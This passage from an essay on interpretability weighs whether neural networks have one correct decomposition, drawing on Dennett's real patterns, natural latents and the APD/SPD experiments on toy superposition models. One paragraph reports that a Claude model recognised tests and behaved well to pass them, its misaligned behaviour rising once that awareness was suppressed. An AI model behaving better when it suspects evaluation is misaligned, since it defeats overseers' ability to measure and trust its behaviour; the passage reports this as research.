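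Smith also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system can know something *tacitly*, without any part of it representing what it knows. A chess program may always move knights legally without containing a statement of how knights move, because its circuits together produce legal moves. Smith's other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave the first a better expected result. Some part of the program must record the decision, but it's possible that nothing smaller than the whole system contains the reasons for it.

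This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the correct explanation of a network is a complete list of its features, but it doesn't establish the constructivist view. Smith argues that a list of features could misdescribe a network that works some other way, and people who hold the ground-truth view would say much the same about bad decompositions. Someone who looks for circuits instead of features could agree with nearly everything in his essay. His argument supports constructivism mainly in cases of tacit knowledge. If no part of a program contains the rule about knights, then "it knows how knights move" describes the program as a whole, and we can't check that description by finding a part that contains the rule.

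### Judging explanations by their use

In late 2025, the Google DeepMind interpretability team announced that it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would focus on problems relevant to the safety of advanced AI. Neel Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, dated 1 December 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers should judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

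The team had learned this from its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and made them better at reconstructing activations, but nobody knew what a given amount of error meant for understanding a model. The researchers learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. But SAEs were good for finding things inside a model that nobody had thought to look for.

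Google DeepMind doesn't deny that networks have a true structure, although, like the constructivists Williams and colleagues, it wants to judge decompositions by what people can do with them. The team writes that it can't rule out success for more ambitious work, which it regards as one bet among several. Its general impression is that networks contain some legible structure along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which is a claim about what is in the network. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes the resulting debate as one between pragmatic work on measurable safety tasks and an ambition to understand networks fully from the bottom up. People on either side could hold either view about ground truth.

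The team's main example is awkward for anyone who judges explanations only by how useful they are. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers compared its activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with this awareness. When they subtracted that direction from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

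The direction was very useful, but the researchers' understanding of what was going on in the model was still highly incomplete. A good explanation has to be more than useful, because this direction is plainly not an excellent explanation of how the model recognises tests.

Even its usefulness depends on what happens inside the model. Google DeepMind notes that the direction might contain something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. If it had happened, we could learn little from the 8 per cent figure about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. A constructivist can say that the better explanation is the one that would predict this, but then we are judging explanations by how accurately they describe the causes of the model's behaviour, and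 we don't choose those causes.

### Does anything go?

One objection to constructivism is that if explanations are only descriptions we choose, nobody can be wrong. If one researcher found a mechanism for capitals and another found a mechanism for cheese in the same weights, each would be entitled to their own description.

Constructivists can answer that choosing the criteria doesn't mean choosing the results. Sharkey chose to count active components, but he doesn't choose which division of a network gets the lowest count. Filan asked whether Sharkey's method might return a network's layers as its components. Sharkey said that it could if every neuron in a three-layer network were active on every input, but such a network would do the same thing to every input, so a single layer could replace it. Suppose instead that half of each layer handles one kind of input and the other half handles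 another kind. If the network is divided into six components that follow this split, only three are active on each input, whereas six components that cut across it are all active every time. Dividing the network into whole layers gives components that are bigger than any input requires.

Even when a standard is arbitrary, the result can depend a lot on the network. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) scores a neuron by dividing its strongest response to any feature by the sum of its positive responses to all features. The paper counts a neuron as monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, but says the exact threshold is arbitrary. A neuron that responds with strength 10 to one feature and 0.02 to another scores about 0.998, so it fails at 0.999 but would pass at 0.99. But in one trained network, a group of neurons scored almost exactly 1, so they count as monosemantic at either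 threshold.

So constructivism doesn't imply that every description is equally good. Most descriptions fail any demanding set of criteria, and the lookup table fails if we require components that survive ablation. It is harder to say why we should use these criteria and not others.

If we prefer short, simple explanations only as a matter of taste, then people who prefer something else aren't making a mistake. A lookup table is good enough for someone who only wants to reproduce the outputs on the training set. People can also differ about which explanations are simple. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides the length of an explanation into an objective part, which comes from the structure of the description, and a subjective part, which depends on how far the meanings of the components are from the ideas the reader already has. By this measure, the best explanation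 for a chess player might not be the best one for a linguist. The paper also makes faithfulness relative, because the interpreter's concerns determine which errors count.

Choosing the criteria doesn't tell us how to weigh them either. Filan suggested that the minimum description length principle should be able to determine the number of components. Sharkey answered that researchers first have to decide how much error to accept and how simple the components must be. He expects a range of best tradeoffs and is not sure that there is a single optimum. But he also wants to set these quantities low enough that he needn't worry about "introducing arbitrary choices". It is hard to see why someone would worry about that if explanations were entirely a matter of choice.

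Constructivists could defend their criteria by pointing to results. Simple descriptions that survive ablation are useful because they tend to hold up on new inputs and predict the effects of changing the network. This is a much better defence than taste, but it assumes that something about the network makes some descriptions succeed and others fail. Believers in ground truth will say that the successful descriptions capture the network's mechanisms. That doesn't follow if several different descriptions succeed, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that simplicity and similar virtues do not always single out one explanation. Constructivists can therefore deny that success points to one correct decomposition, but they still have to explain why some descriptions keep succeeding if they don't capture anything real.

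## A view between the two: patterns that are real because they compress

If some descriptions of a network keep succeeding, they may capture something real, but other descriptions may too. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, took a similar view of beliefs. He held that beliefs are real enough if talking about them lets us predict what people will do, even if nobody ever finds them as separate items in the brain. Many philosophers thought instead that beliefs must either exist, as viruses do, or be a fiction that brain science will one day discard. Dennett argued for his view using pictures of stripes.

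### Stripes and noise

Each of his six pictures, which he calls frames, has ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, a program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars. Random noise then flipped some of the dots, from 1 per cent in the cleanest frame to 50 per cent in the noisiest. At 50 per cent, each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so no trace of the bars remains.

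Suppose you want to send one of these frames. You could send a bit map, which lists every dot as black or white and takes 900 bits. This works for any picture, whether or not it has a pattern. For the cleanest frame, it takes fewer bits to describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit. About nine dots don't fit, and identifying each one takes ten bits, so the list takes about 90 bits.

Listing wrong dots one at a time takes more bits as the noise increases, and at 10 per cent noise it saves almost nothing. But more efficient codes exist. If a share *p* of the dots is wrong, information theory shows that identifying them takes at least about 900 × (−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)) bits.

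| Dots that are wrong | Bits needed to say which |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the bars adds a little to each figure, and how much depends on the language we use. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The bars are therefore real in every frame except the last.

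Patterns in this sense can exist without anyone noticing them. If we rewrite a frame as a string of hexadecimal digits, we no longer see any bars, but a short description of the data still exists. Creatures with different senses might spot the pattern at once.

The standard also rules out naming the frames A to F and sending only the letter, because this works only if the receiver already has the six pictures. A system with a name for every possible frame of 900 dots would need names up to 900 bits long. The lookup table that gave each training example its own component has a similar flaw, because it needs another entry for every new example.

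### Two observers who both win

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who both get rich betting on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on the bars in the frame with 33 per cent noise and sets his odds to allow for that many mistakes. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his much more complicated rule is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown tells Jones that the bars are a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if they were an illusion, and that his simple rule lets him make more bets than Brown can.

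Which description is better to use depends on how serious errors would be and how much calculation we can do. Engineers make this kind of choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, and Bushnaq and colleagues make it when they prefer a short, mostly faithful description to a longer, more faithful one.

This example poses little problem for the ground-truth view, since Brown's pattern consists of Jones's bars and something extra, so we can treat the bars as an approximation to it. Another of Dennett's examples poses a bigger problem. In it, Brown and Jones explain Ella's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their accounts are broadly similar, but they sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is right in some of these disagreements, and the record of who was right doesn't help either improve his account. Dennett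 concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns", with no deeper fact about which account is right.

Dennett argues only that this is possible, and someone who knew both accounts might still do better than either man. Suppose that Brown and Jones each get 80 out of 100 yes-or-no predictions right. They agree on 80 of the questions and are right about 70 of these, and each is right about 10 of the other 20. Knowing both accounts doesn't help us guess right more often, but we can be 87.5 per cent sure when they agree and only 50 per cent sure when they don't. This gives us a third pattern that predicts better than the other two. Dennett could reply that it is harder to use and doesn't make the others any less real.

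On Dennett's view, both sides are partly right. Believers in ground truth are right that people find patterns instead of inventing them, and that someone can be wrong about a pattern. Astrologers, for example, see an elaborate system of patterns in the world, yet Dennett notes that nobody has got rich by betting on them, "but only by selling the patterns to others". Constructivists are right that the data may contain several real patterns, and that we choose between them on practical grounds.

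The test is easy to pass, though, because a description only has to be shorter than the bit map. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) argues that it is unclear how realist Dennett's account is, and proposes a stricter test in which a short program must be able to compute the interpretation that matches the pattern to the physical system. This would presumably count against an elegant account of a network if the account needs a long list of special cases to fit the weights.

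We also have to decide which data a description should compress. Dennett made a second set of striped pictures by scattering dots around five centres and repeatedly applying a majority vote to small groups of neighbouring dots, which sharpened the edges. He thinks it can be rational to describe these pictures as bars too, and to ignore how they were made. But people who study how a network works can't ignore how it produces its outputs, because a transcoder may reproduce a layer's outputs by a different mechanism. We can account for this within the real-patterns view by including the results of ablations in the data. A description that predicts only the ordinary outputs then misses much of the data.

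### When two descriptions must agree

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that rival accounts of someone's beliefs are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees on one and 0 on the other, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real. Dennett thought this was a bad analogy, because Brown and Jones make different predictions. Some pairs of descriptions may be like the temperature scales and others like Brown and Jones, so we need a way to tell them apart.

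*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which translation is guaranteed. Two observers, Alice and Bob, make exactly the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but their models may explain these observations with different hidden variables, or *latents*. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks a series of numbers comes from rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network. Does anything in Bob's network correspond to the bias of Alice's die?

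The answer depends on two conditions that a latent Λ may satisfy:

- **Mediation.** The latent explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. If we know Λ, then X₁ gives us no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either set of observations is enough to work out the latent. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The approximate version allows a little uncertainty, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is the number of bits of information still missing.

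A *natural latent* satisfies both. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, we can work out the temperature from any reasonably large region. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed state of a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that every mediating latent determines every redundant latent. Roughly, X₁ and X₂ both contain the redundant latent, so it is part of what they share. The mediator accounts for everything they share, so it must contain the redundant latent too. If the conditions hold only approximately, with errors ε<sub>med</sub> and ε<sub>red</sub>, knowing the mediator leaves at most ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub> bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent.

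So if Alice's latent is natural, we can compute it from any latent in Bob's model that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent may contain other information too. If Bob's latent is also natural, we can compute each from the other, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that a mediating latent has this guarantee only if it is natural. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂. Alice's latent must then be computable from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be computable from X₂ alone as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

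### A coin of unknown bias

In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once we know the bias.

The winning side is approximately redundant, because both batches usually have the same winner. The winners are likely to differ only if the bias is very close to one half. A batch of 1,000 flips lets us estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so there is roughly a 6 per cent chance that the winner is in real doubt. In those cases we lack about one bit of information about the winner, so the average over all cases is about 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell calculate it as 0.058. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias lacks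 at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of information about which side won the first batch.

We can't work out the bias from the winner, because heads could have won with a bias of 0.6 or 0.9. The winner also fails to mediate between the batches, because even if we know heads won, 900 heads in the first batch should make us expect about 900 in the second. The bias is approximately a natural latent, since it does mediate between the batches and we can estimate it well from either one.

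This works only because the batches are large. If X₁ and X₂ were single flips, we couldn't learn much about the bias from either one. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide up the observations, so the result still depends partly on that choice.

### When the guarantee fails

An exact natural latent need not exist. Suppose one variable is the toss of a fair coin and the other is a report of the toss that is right 99 per cent of the time. No informative fact can be worked out with certainty both from the toss alone and from the report alone, so there is no exact natural latent. The toss comes close, since the report leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", meaning that they almost never occur, and notes that 1 per cent of noise destroys them. *Two Classical Answers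 to What Do Two Variables Share* explains that, in general, the most information we can recover from each of two variables separately, when it must be the same information, is less than the least we need to explain their connection. In practice, the theory therefore has to rely on approximations.

The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not small disagreements between Alice and Bob. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which someone sends a million-bit message down a line. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each allows a tiny chance that the other is right, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind. That is small compared with a million bits, yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message and Bob's is empty. A commenter replied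 that Alice and Bob have very different pictures of the world, and that two systems trained on similar data may not differ in this way.

### From data to the parts of a network

A latent is a variable in someone's model of data, not a part of a network, but *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes how an interpretability researcher might use the theorem. She would first have to show that some activations in Bob's network mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100. She would then know that those activations encode the bias of Alice's die. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth warned that anyone who applies the work directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused".

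Applying this idea to components made of parameters takes a further step, because a parameter has the same value for every input. That makes it trivially redundant, but it can't explain why two sets of observations vary together. Researchers would have to use something that changes with the input, such as how much each component contributes to the output. Even then, they would still need ablation to find out whether the network uses the information they found.

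The theorem also doesn't determine how to divide a latent into parts. We can describe the model that represents coloured shapes with six directions, one for each colour and each shape, or with nine, one for each combination. The two descriptions contain the same information, because we can compute either from the other, but they divide it into different parts, and the dispute over decomposition is about how to make that division.

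Compression has a similar limitation, because a compressed file is shorter than the original text but doesn't divide it into meaningful parts. *Condensation and Relevance* contrasts compression, which mixes information together, with *condensation*, which sorts it into separate pieces. Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, favours models that attach each piece of information only to the observations it affects.

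*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* illustrates this with points that fall into four clusters in two groups. A good model has one latent for each cluster and others for what the clusters in a group share. A model that generates all the points from a single block of random numbers might predict equally well, but it scores badly. If two models meet Eisenstat's standard perfectly, we can translate between them one concept at a time, where a concept is a latent together with the more general ones above it. Natural latents are a special case of this. Condensation is therefore closer to a theory of decomposition, but it is still about data, and its perfect form requires every latent to be recoverable from any single observation it affects.

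The real-patterns view predicts that a network will have several good decompositions, and that we can translate between some of them. For example, the sex of a person in a story may be roughly a natural latent between the pronouns in the first half and those in the second. If two methods each find a variable that plays this role, we should be able to compute one variable from the other, even if the methods locate them in different neurons.

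Other parts of a network may have nothing like a natural latent. These may include the messy rules of thumb that Google DeepMind suspects are common. Two decompositions of such a part might both predict well even though neither can be translated into the other. On the real-patterns view, both would still describe something real, whereas someone who believes in a ground truth would expect at least one to fail a better test.

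## A worked example: five features in two dimensions

We can compare the three views on a network small enough for us to write down rival decompositions and work out the drawbacks of each. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained such a network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to show that superposition happens. They argued that superposition is the network's ground truth and "isn't just a useful post-hoc interpretation". Braun and colleagues later used the same network for the first test of their method for splitting parameters.

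### A pentagon of features

The network takes in five numbers, squeezes them into two and tries to recover the original five:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of five inputs, and x̂ is the network's reconstruction of it. The matrix W has two rows and five columns, so Wx is a pair of numbers, which we can draw as a point on a plane. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and it converts the point back into five numbers. The network then adds b, a list of five constants called biases, and the ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

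Elhage and colleagues did not know the true features of real data, so they made synthetic data in which each of the five inputs is a feature. A feature is either 0 (off) or a random strength between 0 and 1 (on). Column c of W is the point on the plane that the network assigns to feature c at full strength.

The positions of these points depend on the data. If the features are on all the time, the network gives the two most important ones directions at right angles and ignores the other three. If all five matter equally and each is on 5 per cent of the time, the columns of W form a regular pentagon.

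Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If the columns have length 1, a feature of strength 1 reads as 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, but the network needs a negative bias to remove the 0.31s, and longer columns to compensate for that bias. With columns of length 1.20 and biases of −0.45, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 1 and the others come out as 0. But a feature of strength 0.5 comes out as only 0.28, so the trained values have to be a compromise.

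The network does much worse if two features that aren't neighbours are both on at full strength. Their points add up to a point in the direction of the feature between them. With the same weights, the network outputs 0.45 for that feature, which is off, and 0 for the two that are on. But when each feature is on only 5 per cent of the time, two or more are on at once in only about 2 per cent of inputs, so these mistakes add little to the network's average error.

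### How APD divides a network

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) starts with several random matrices of the same shape as W and trains them to become components. Braun and colleagues treat the biases as a single component that is always active. The training has three aims, each with its own measure of how far the components fall short.

Faithfulness means that the components add up to W, so APD measures the average squared difference between each entry of W and the matching entry of the components' sum.

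Minimality is the aim of using few components per input. To test it, APD picks the components that seem to matter most for an input, runs the network with only those, and measures how much the output differs from the original network's.

To measure simplicity, APD would ideally add up the ranks of the components in use. But rank is a whole number, so training can't reduce it gradually. APD instead penalises a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. When one reaches zero, the rank falls by one.

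Sharkey described each training update to Filan as two runs forwards through the network and two backwards:

1. Run the network on an input, using all the components added together.
2. Work backwards from the output to find how sensitive it is to each parameter, and use these sensitivities to give each component an importance score, called an attribution.
3. Run the network again, using only the *k* components with the highest scores.
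4. Work backwards again and adjust those components so that their output moves closer to the original network's.

The neuron with weights (2, −1) shows how the scoring works. On the input (3, 4), a small increase in the first weight raises the output by three times as much, and a small increase in the second raises it by four times as much. APD multiplies these sensitivities by the component's own weights, adds up the results and ignores the sign. The component (2, 0) therefore scores 6 and (0, −1) scores 4. The three components of the lookup table, (0, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, −1.5), score 2, 3 and 3. APD would therefore notice that the second component and the leftover both affect this input, even though their effects cancel. (If a network has several outputs, APD takes a kind of average over them.)

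These scores are only estimates. They measure the effect of a small change to a component, which can differ a lot from the effect of ablating it completely. Sharkey said he was keen to replace this part of the method.

The fourth step makes components specialise. If one component happens to matter slightly more than another when feature 1 is on, it is more likely to be among the *k* that APD keeps. APD then adjusts it to handle more of the computation for feature 1, so it scores even higher the next time feature 1 is on.

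In practice, APD chooses the highest-scoring components across a whole batch of inputs, so *k* is an average and needn't be a whole number. For the pentagon network, Braun and colleagues set it to 0.211, which meant keeping 432 components for a batch of 2,048 inputs. An average below one makes sense here because 77 per cent of the inputs have no features on.

### Five columns

Braun and colleagues propose that APD should find one component for each feature. Component c is W with every column except column c set to zero. If we write W as its five columns, (w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄, w₅), the first component is (w₁, 0, 0, 0, 0), the second is (0, w₂, 0, 0, 0), and so on.

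These components add up to W. Each has rank 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero matrix, because it sends every input to a point on one line. Each input should need only the components for the features that are on. If only feature 1 is on, the other columns are multiplied by zero and add nothing to the point in the plane. On the way back, they produce only readings that the bias and the ReLU remove. We can therefore keep only the first column of W and get almost the same output.

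The argument needs that "almost". With columns of length 1.20 and biases of −0.45, the network gives the right output when a single feature is on at full strength. But when two features that aren't neighbours are both on, it wrongly outputs 0.45 for the feature between them. Removing that feature's column removes the error, so by the ablation test the column matters on an input where its feature is off. Someone who believes in the five mechanisms has to treat this effect as interference, not as part of what the network is doing. That is reasonable for a mistake that occurs in at most 2 per cent of inputs, but it doesn't follow from the weights alone.

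Sharkey told Filan that these five components count as the ground truth because they are faithful, minimal and simple, which are the properties APD was designed to recover. Braun and colleagues call them "reasonable candidates" for the same reasons. So the right answer in this test is the one that does well by APD's own criteria. If APD finds the five columns, that shows its training procedure can find components that meet these criteria, but not that the criteria are right.

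The choice of answer isn't completely circular. The designers put five independent features into the data, and the network does let us remove four of the columns when only the fifth feature is on. But being able to remove them doesn't favour the columns over a decomposition that leaves W in one piece, which trivially passes any ablation test.

### How well APD does

Braun and colleagues score APD on direction and length. For each column of W, they find the component whose corresponding column is closest in direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two columns, which is 1 if the directions are identical. They then divide the length of the component's column by the length of the original. They also ran the test on a larger version of the network, with 40 features and 10 dimensions.

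| Network | Average cosine | Average length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

A cosine of 0.998 means an angle of less than 4 degrees, so the directions are almost perfect. The lengths are about 11 per cent too short in the small network and 6 or 7 per cent too short in the larger one. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference between features causes each component to learn small amounts of the others' columns.

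The scores don't show whether APD separated the columns of W. They compare each column with the same column of the best-matching component and don't measure what else that component contains, so a single component equal to W would score a perfect 1 on both measures. The evidence that APD separated the columns comes from Braun and colleagues' plots of the individual components.

The researchers also gave APD a lot of help. Sharkey said his team could search for a value of *k* that produced the ground-truth mechanisms because they already knew those mechanisms. The small network was especially hard to get right. Braun and colleagues describe training on it as "very brittle", and to make it work they had to change how they calculated the attributions, a change that didn't help in other cases. Elhage and colleagues had also had trouble with two dimensions, so they trained each network several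 times and kept the best result.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that APD found the right mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings. Their successor method, SPD, needs less tuning. It drops *k* and the gradient-based scores, and instead learns to predict how far each component can be ablated on a given input. It checks these predictions by shrinking the supposedly unimportant components by random amounts. On the same two networks, SPD reached an average cosine of 1.000, with length ratios of 0.993 and 1.010. Its components are all rank-one, so it can't get a perfect score by returning W as a single component.

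These results make it hard to dismiss the five columns as an accident of APD's settings. But both methods look for parts that are faithful, simple and rarely needed, so their agreement doesn't show whether another standard would lead to different parts.

### The cost of each decomposition

We can compare the columns with their alternatives by keeping the weights fixed and changing only how often the features are on. We calculated the figures below ourselves; they are not results from the experiments. We count a component as in use whenever it handles a feature that is on, and we ignore interference.

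Suppose each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, 5*p* features are on for each input, so 5*p* of the five columns are in use. Each column is a component of rank 1, so the average total rank in use is also 5*p*.

One alternative is to leave W undivided. W is then in use whenever at least one feature is on, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. Its rank is 2 because its five columns span a plane, so the average rank in use is 2(1 − (1 − *p*)⁵).

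Another rival decomposition splits W into its two rows, one for the horizontal positions of the five points and one for the vertical positions. These components also add up to W, and each has rank 1. If the pentagon is turned so that feature 1 points horizontally, feature 1 needs only the horizontal component, and the other features need both. Standard ways of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, would give a similar result. Braun and colleagues point out that such methods can find at most two components here, so they cannot return the five columns.

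| Decomposition | Components in use, *p* = 0.05 | Rank in use, *p* = 0.05 | Components in use, *p* = 0.5 | Rank in use, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five columns | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| W undivided | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| Two rows | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

If we care only about the number of components, keeping the matrix W whole is never worse than splitting it into columns. Any input that needs W also needs at least one column, and more if several features are on. Minimality therefore can't favor the split without simplicity.

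On rank alone, the columns beat the undivided matrix only when *p* is below about 0.355. At *p* = 0.05, an input rarely has more than one feature on, so a single column of rank 1 usually replaces a matrix of rank 2. At *p* = 0.5, an input has 2.5 features on, on average. Using two or three separate columns to describe movement in a two-dimensional plane makes little sense, and both alternatives now beat the columns on both measures.

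The result also depends on how we weigh rank against the number of components. If one unit of rank counts as much as one component, the columns score 0.50 at *p* = 0.05 and the undivided matrix scores 0.68, where lower is better. With this weighting, the columns stop scoring better when *p* reaches about 0.2, well below 0.355. If a unit of rank counts less than about 12 per cent as much as a component, the undivided matrix scores better even at *p* = 0.05.

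Braun and colleagues acknowledge that they have to choose these weights. In their idealised measure of description length, α sets the weight given to rank, "controlling the resolution of our decomposition". If α is zero, all the components merge and the method returns the whole network. As α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank 1. In training, they set the weights for minimality and simplicity to 1 and 0.7 in the small network, and to 10 and 20 in the larger one. These weights apply to the quantities that APD can train on, so they aren't comparable with the 12 per cent figure. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that the three aims can conflict, so in practice "we quantify how much we care about each property".

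SPD avoids one of these choices. It uses only rank-one pieces, so it doesn't have to weigh their rank against their number. The frequency of the features still matters, because by the same arithmetic two rows score better than five columns once *p* rises above about a third. Someone also has to decide which pieces to group into one component. Bushnaq and colleagues could see the groups for themselves in the toy models, but they say that larger networks will need an automatic way to find them.

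### Whether the data are part of the network

Someone who believes in ground truth could reply that we don't get to choose *p*, because Braun and colleagues trained the network on features that were active 5 per cent of the time. That frequency is as much a fact about the network as its weights are. At 5 per cent, the columns are the better description unless the penalty on rank is very small.

This reply is stronger than it may seem, because the training data helped shape the weights. The pentagon exists only because the features were rare. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature at zero. So asking how to divide the pentagon at *p* = 0.5 means asking about a network that training on such data might never have produced.

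But suppose someone wrote the same weights by hand, with no training data. This network would give the same output as the trained one on every input, and every ablation would have the same effect. If the trained network has a correct decomposition only because of its training data, then the handwritten copy either has no correct decomposition or gets one from the data people choose to run it on. Someone who believes in a ground truth could reply that mechanisms belong to a network together with its history, much as biologists explain what an organ is for by how it evolved. That position is coherent, but it means we couldn't find the mechanisms by examining the weights alone.

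The training data also don't determine how heavily to penalise rank. Believers in ground truth can fairly say that this hardly matters at *p* = 0.05, where the columns are the better description under a wide range of weightings. It matters much more for features that are on 20 or 30 per cent of the time, because fairly ordinary choices of weighting then change the answer. A constructivist would say that in these cases there is nothing to discover beyond the penalties each description incurs. On the real-patterns view, the columns and the rows may both be real patterns in the weights, and the data determine which is more efficient to use.

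### When nothing can be divided

Filan worried that this network tests whether a method can find how features are stored more than whether it can find how a network computes. Sharkey shared the worry and suggested adding another matrix. After W compresses the features into a point on the plane, the new matrix would rotate that point by a fixed angle before the network expands it again. He would want APD to find the same components as before, plus one for the rotation.

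The rotation should stay a single component because almost every input with a feature on needs both of its dimensions. Splitting it into a horizontal and a vertical part would lower the rank in use only on inputs that are exactly horizontal or vertical. For the pentagon at *p* = 0.05, the split would reduce the average rank in use from 0.45 to 0.41 but raise the average number of components in use from 0.23 to 0.41.

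Sharkey thought his team might have tried this experiment but couldn't remember the result. Bushnaq and colleagues later tried a similar one, with an extra matrix that leaves every point unchanged. APD failed to find the expected mechanisms in this network. SPD found five pieces for W and two for the extra matrix, and its spare pieces shrank to almost nothing. In the larger network, it found 40 and 10. This supports the claim that decomposing parameters avoids feature splitting, because SPD didn't use its spare pieces to describe the extra matrix in finer detail. But researchers still had to recognise that the two pieces for the extra matrix belonged together, because SPD can produce only rank-one pieces. The two pieces aren't significant individually, since parts along any two perpendicular directions would add up to the same matrix.

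In Sharkey's other limiting case, every input uses the whole network, so APD would return the network as a single component. He suspects this is true of networks that do clock arithmetic, and he accepts that APD wouldn't then explain how the parts of that component interact. The same thing happens with the pentagon when *p* = 1. Every feature is always on, so splitting the matrix into its five columns takes five components with a total rank of 5, while leaving it undivided takes one component of rank 2. The undivided matrix is now the better description, even though the weights are the same as at *p* = 0.05, where the columns were better.

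## Whether designers know what their own networks do

A toy model can settle an argument about explanation only if somebody knows what the network does. The designers of the pentagon network chose its task and its data, but training set the weights. Other designers write the weights by hand, or use a compiler that turns a program into weights. They know more about their networks, but someone can know exactly how a network was built without knowing whether there is one correct way to divide it into parts.

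### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues tested APD on a second network, which takes in 100 numbers between −1 and 1. Each number is a feature and is zero 99 per cent of the time. The network should turn each number xᵢ into yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), so 0.5 should become 1 and −0.5 should stay as it is.

A fixed matrix first gives each feature a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The *residual connection* passes the features on unchanged, which supplies the xᵢ term, while a layer of 50 ReLU neurons has to compute the ReLU(xᵢ) term. The first matrix, with its rows and columns swapped, then converts the sum of the two back into 100 numbers.

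The obvious solution is to give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the other 50. When a feature is on, ignoring its ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6, so this solution has an average error of 1/12, or about 0.083, over all the features. The trained network had a lower error, about 0.06, and treated all the features much the same. For an input of 1, for example, it gave about 1.6 instead of 2. It seemed to compute all 100 functions by spreading each one over several neurons, which Braun and colleagues called *compressed computation*.

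Braun and colleagues took the ground truth to be one mechanism per function. Sharkey told Filan that "we basically get to define what the minimal set of components is", because the team chose so much about the data. APD found a component for each function. To test them, the team removed half of the components at a time. The output barely changed when they kept the components for the active features, but the error rose sharply when they removed those components.

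The match wasn't perfect, and it depended on APD's settings. On average, one feature is on per input, but Braun and colleagues set APD to keep 1.28 components. At that setting, APD split some functions between several components. When they lowered the setting to 1, more components handled two functions each. Someone who didn't already expect one component per function would have struggled to choose between these results.

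### What the network was really doing

Bhagat and colleagues (2025) examined the network more closely in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. Stefan Heimersheim, a lead author on the APD paper, supervised the work.

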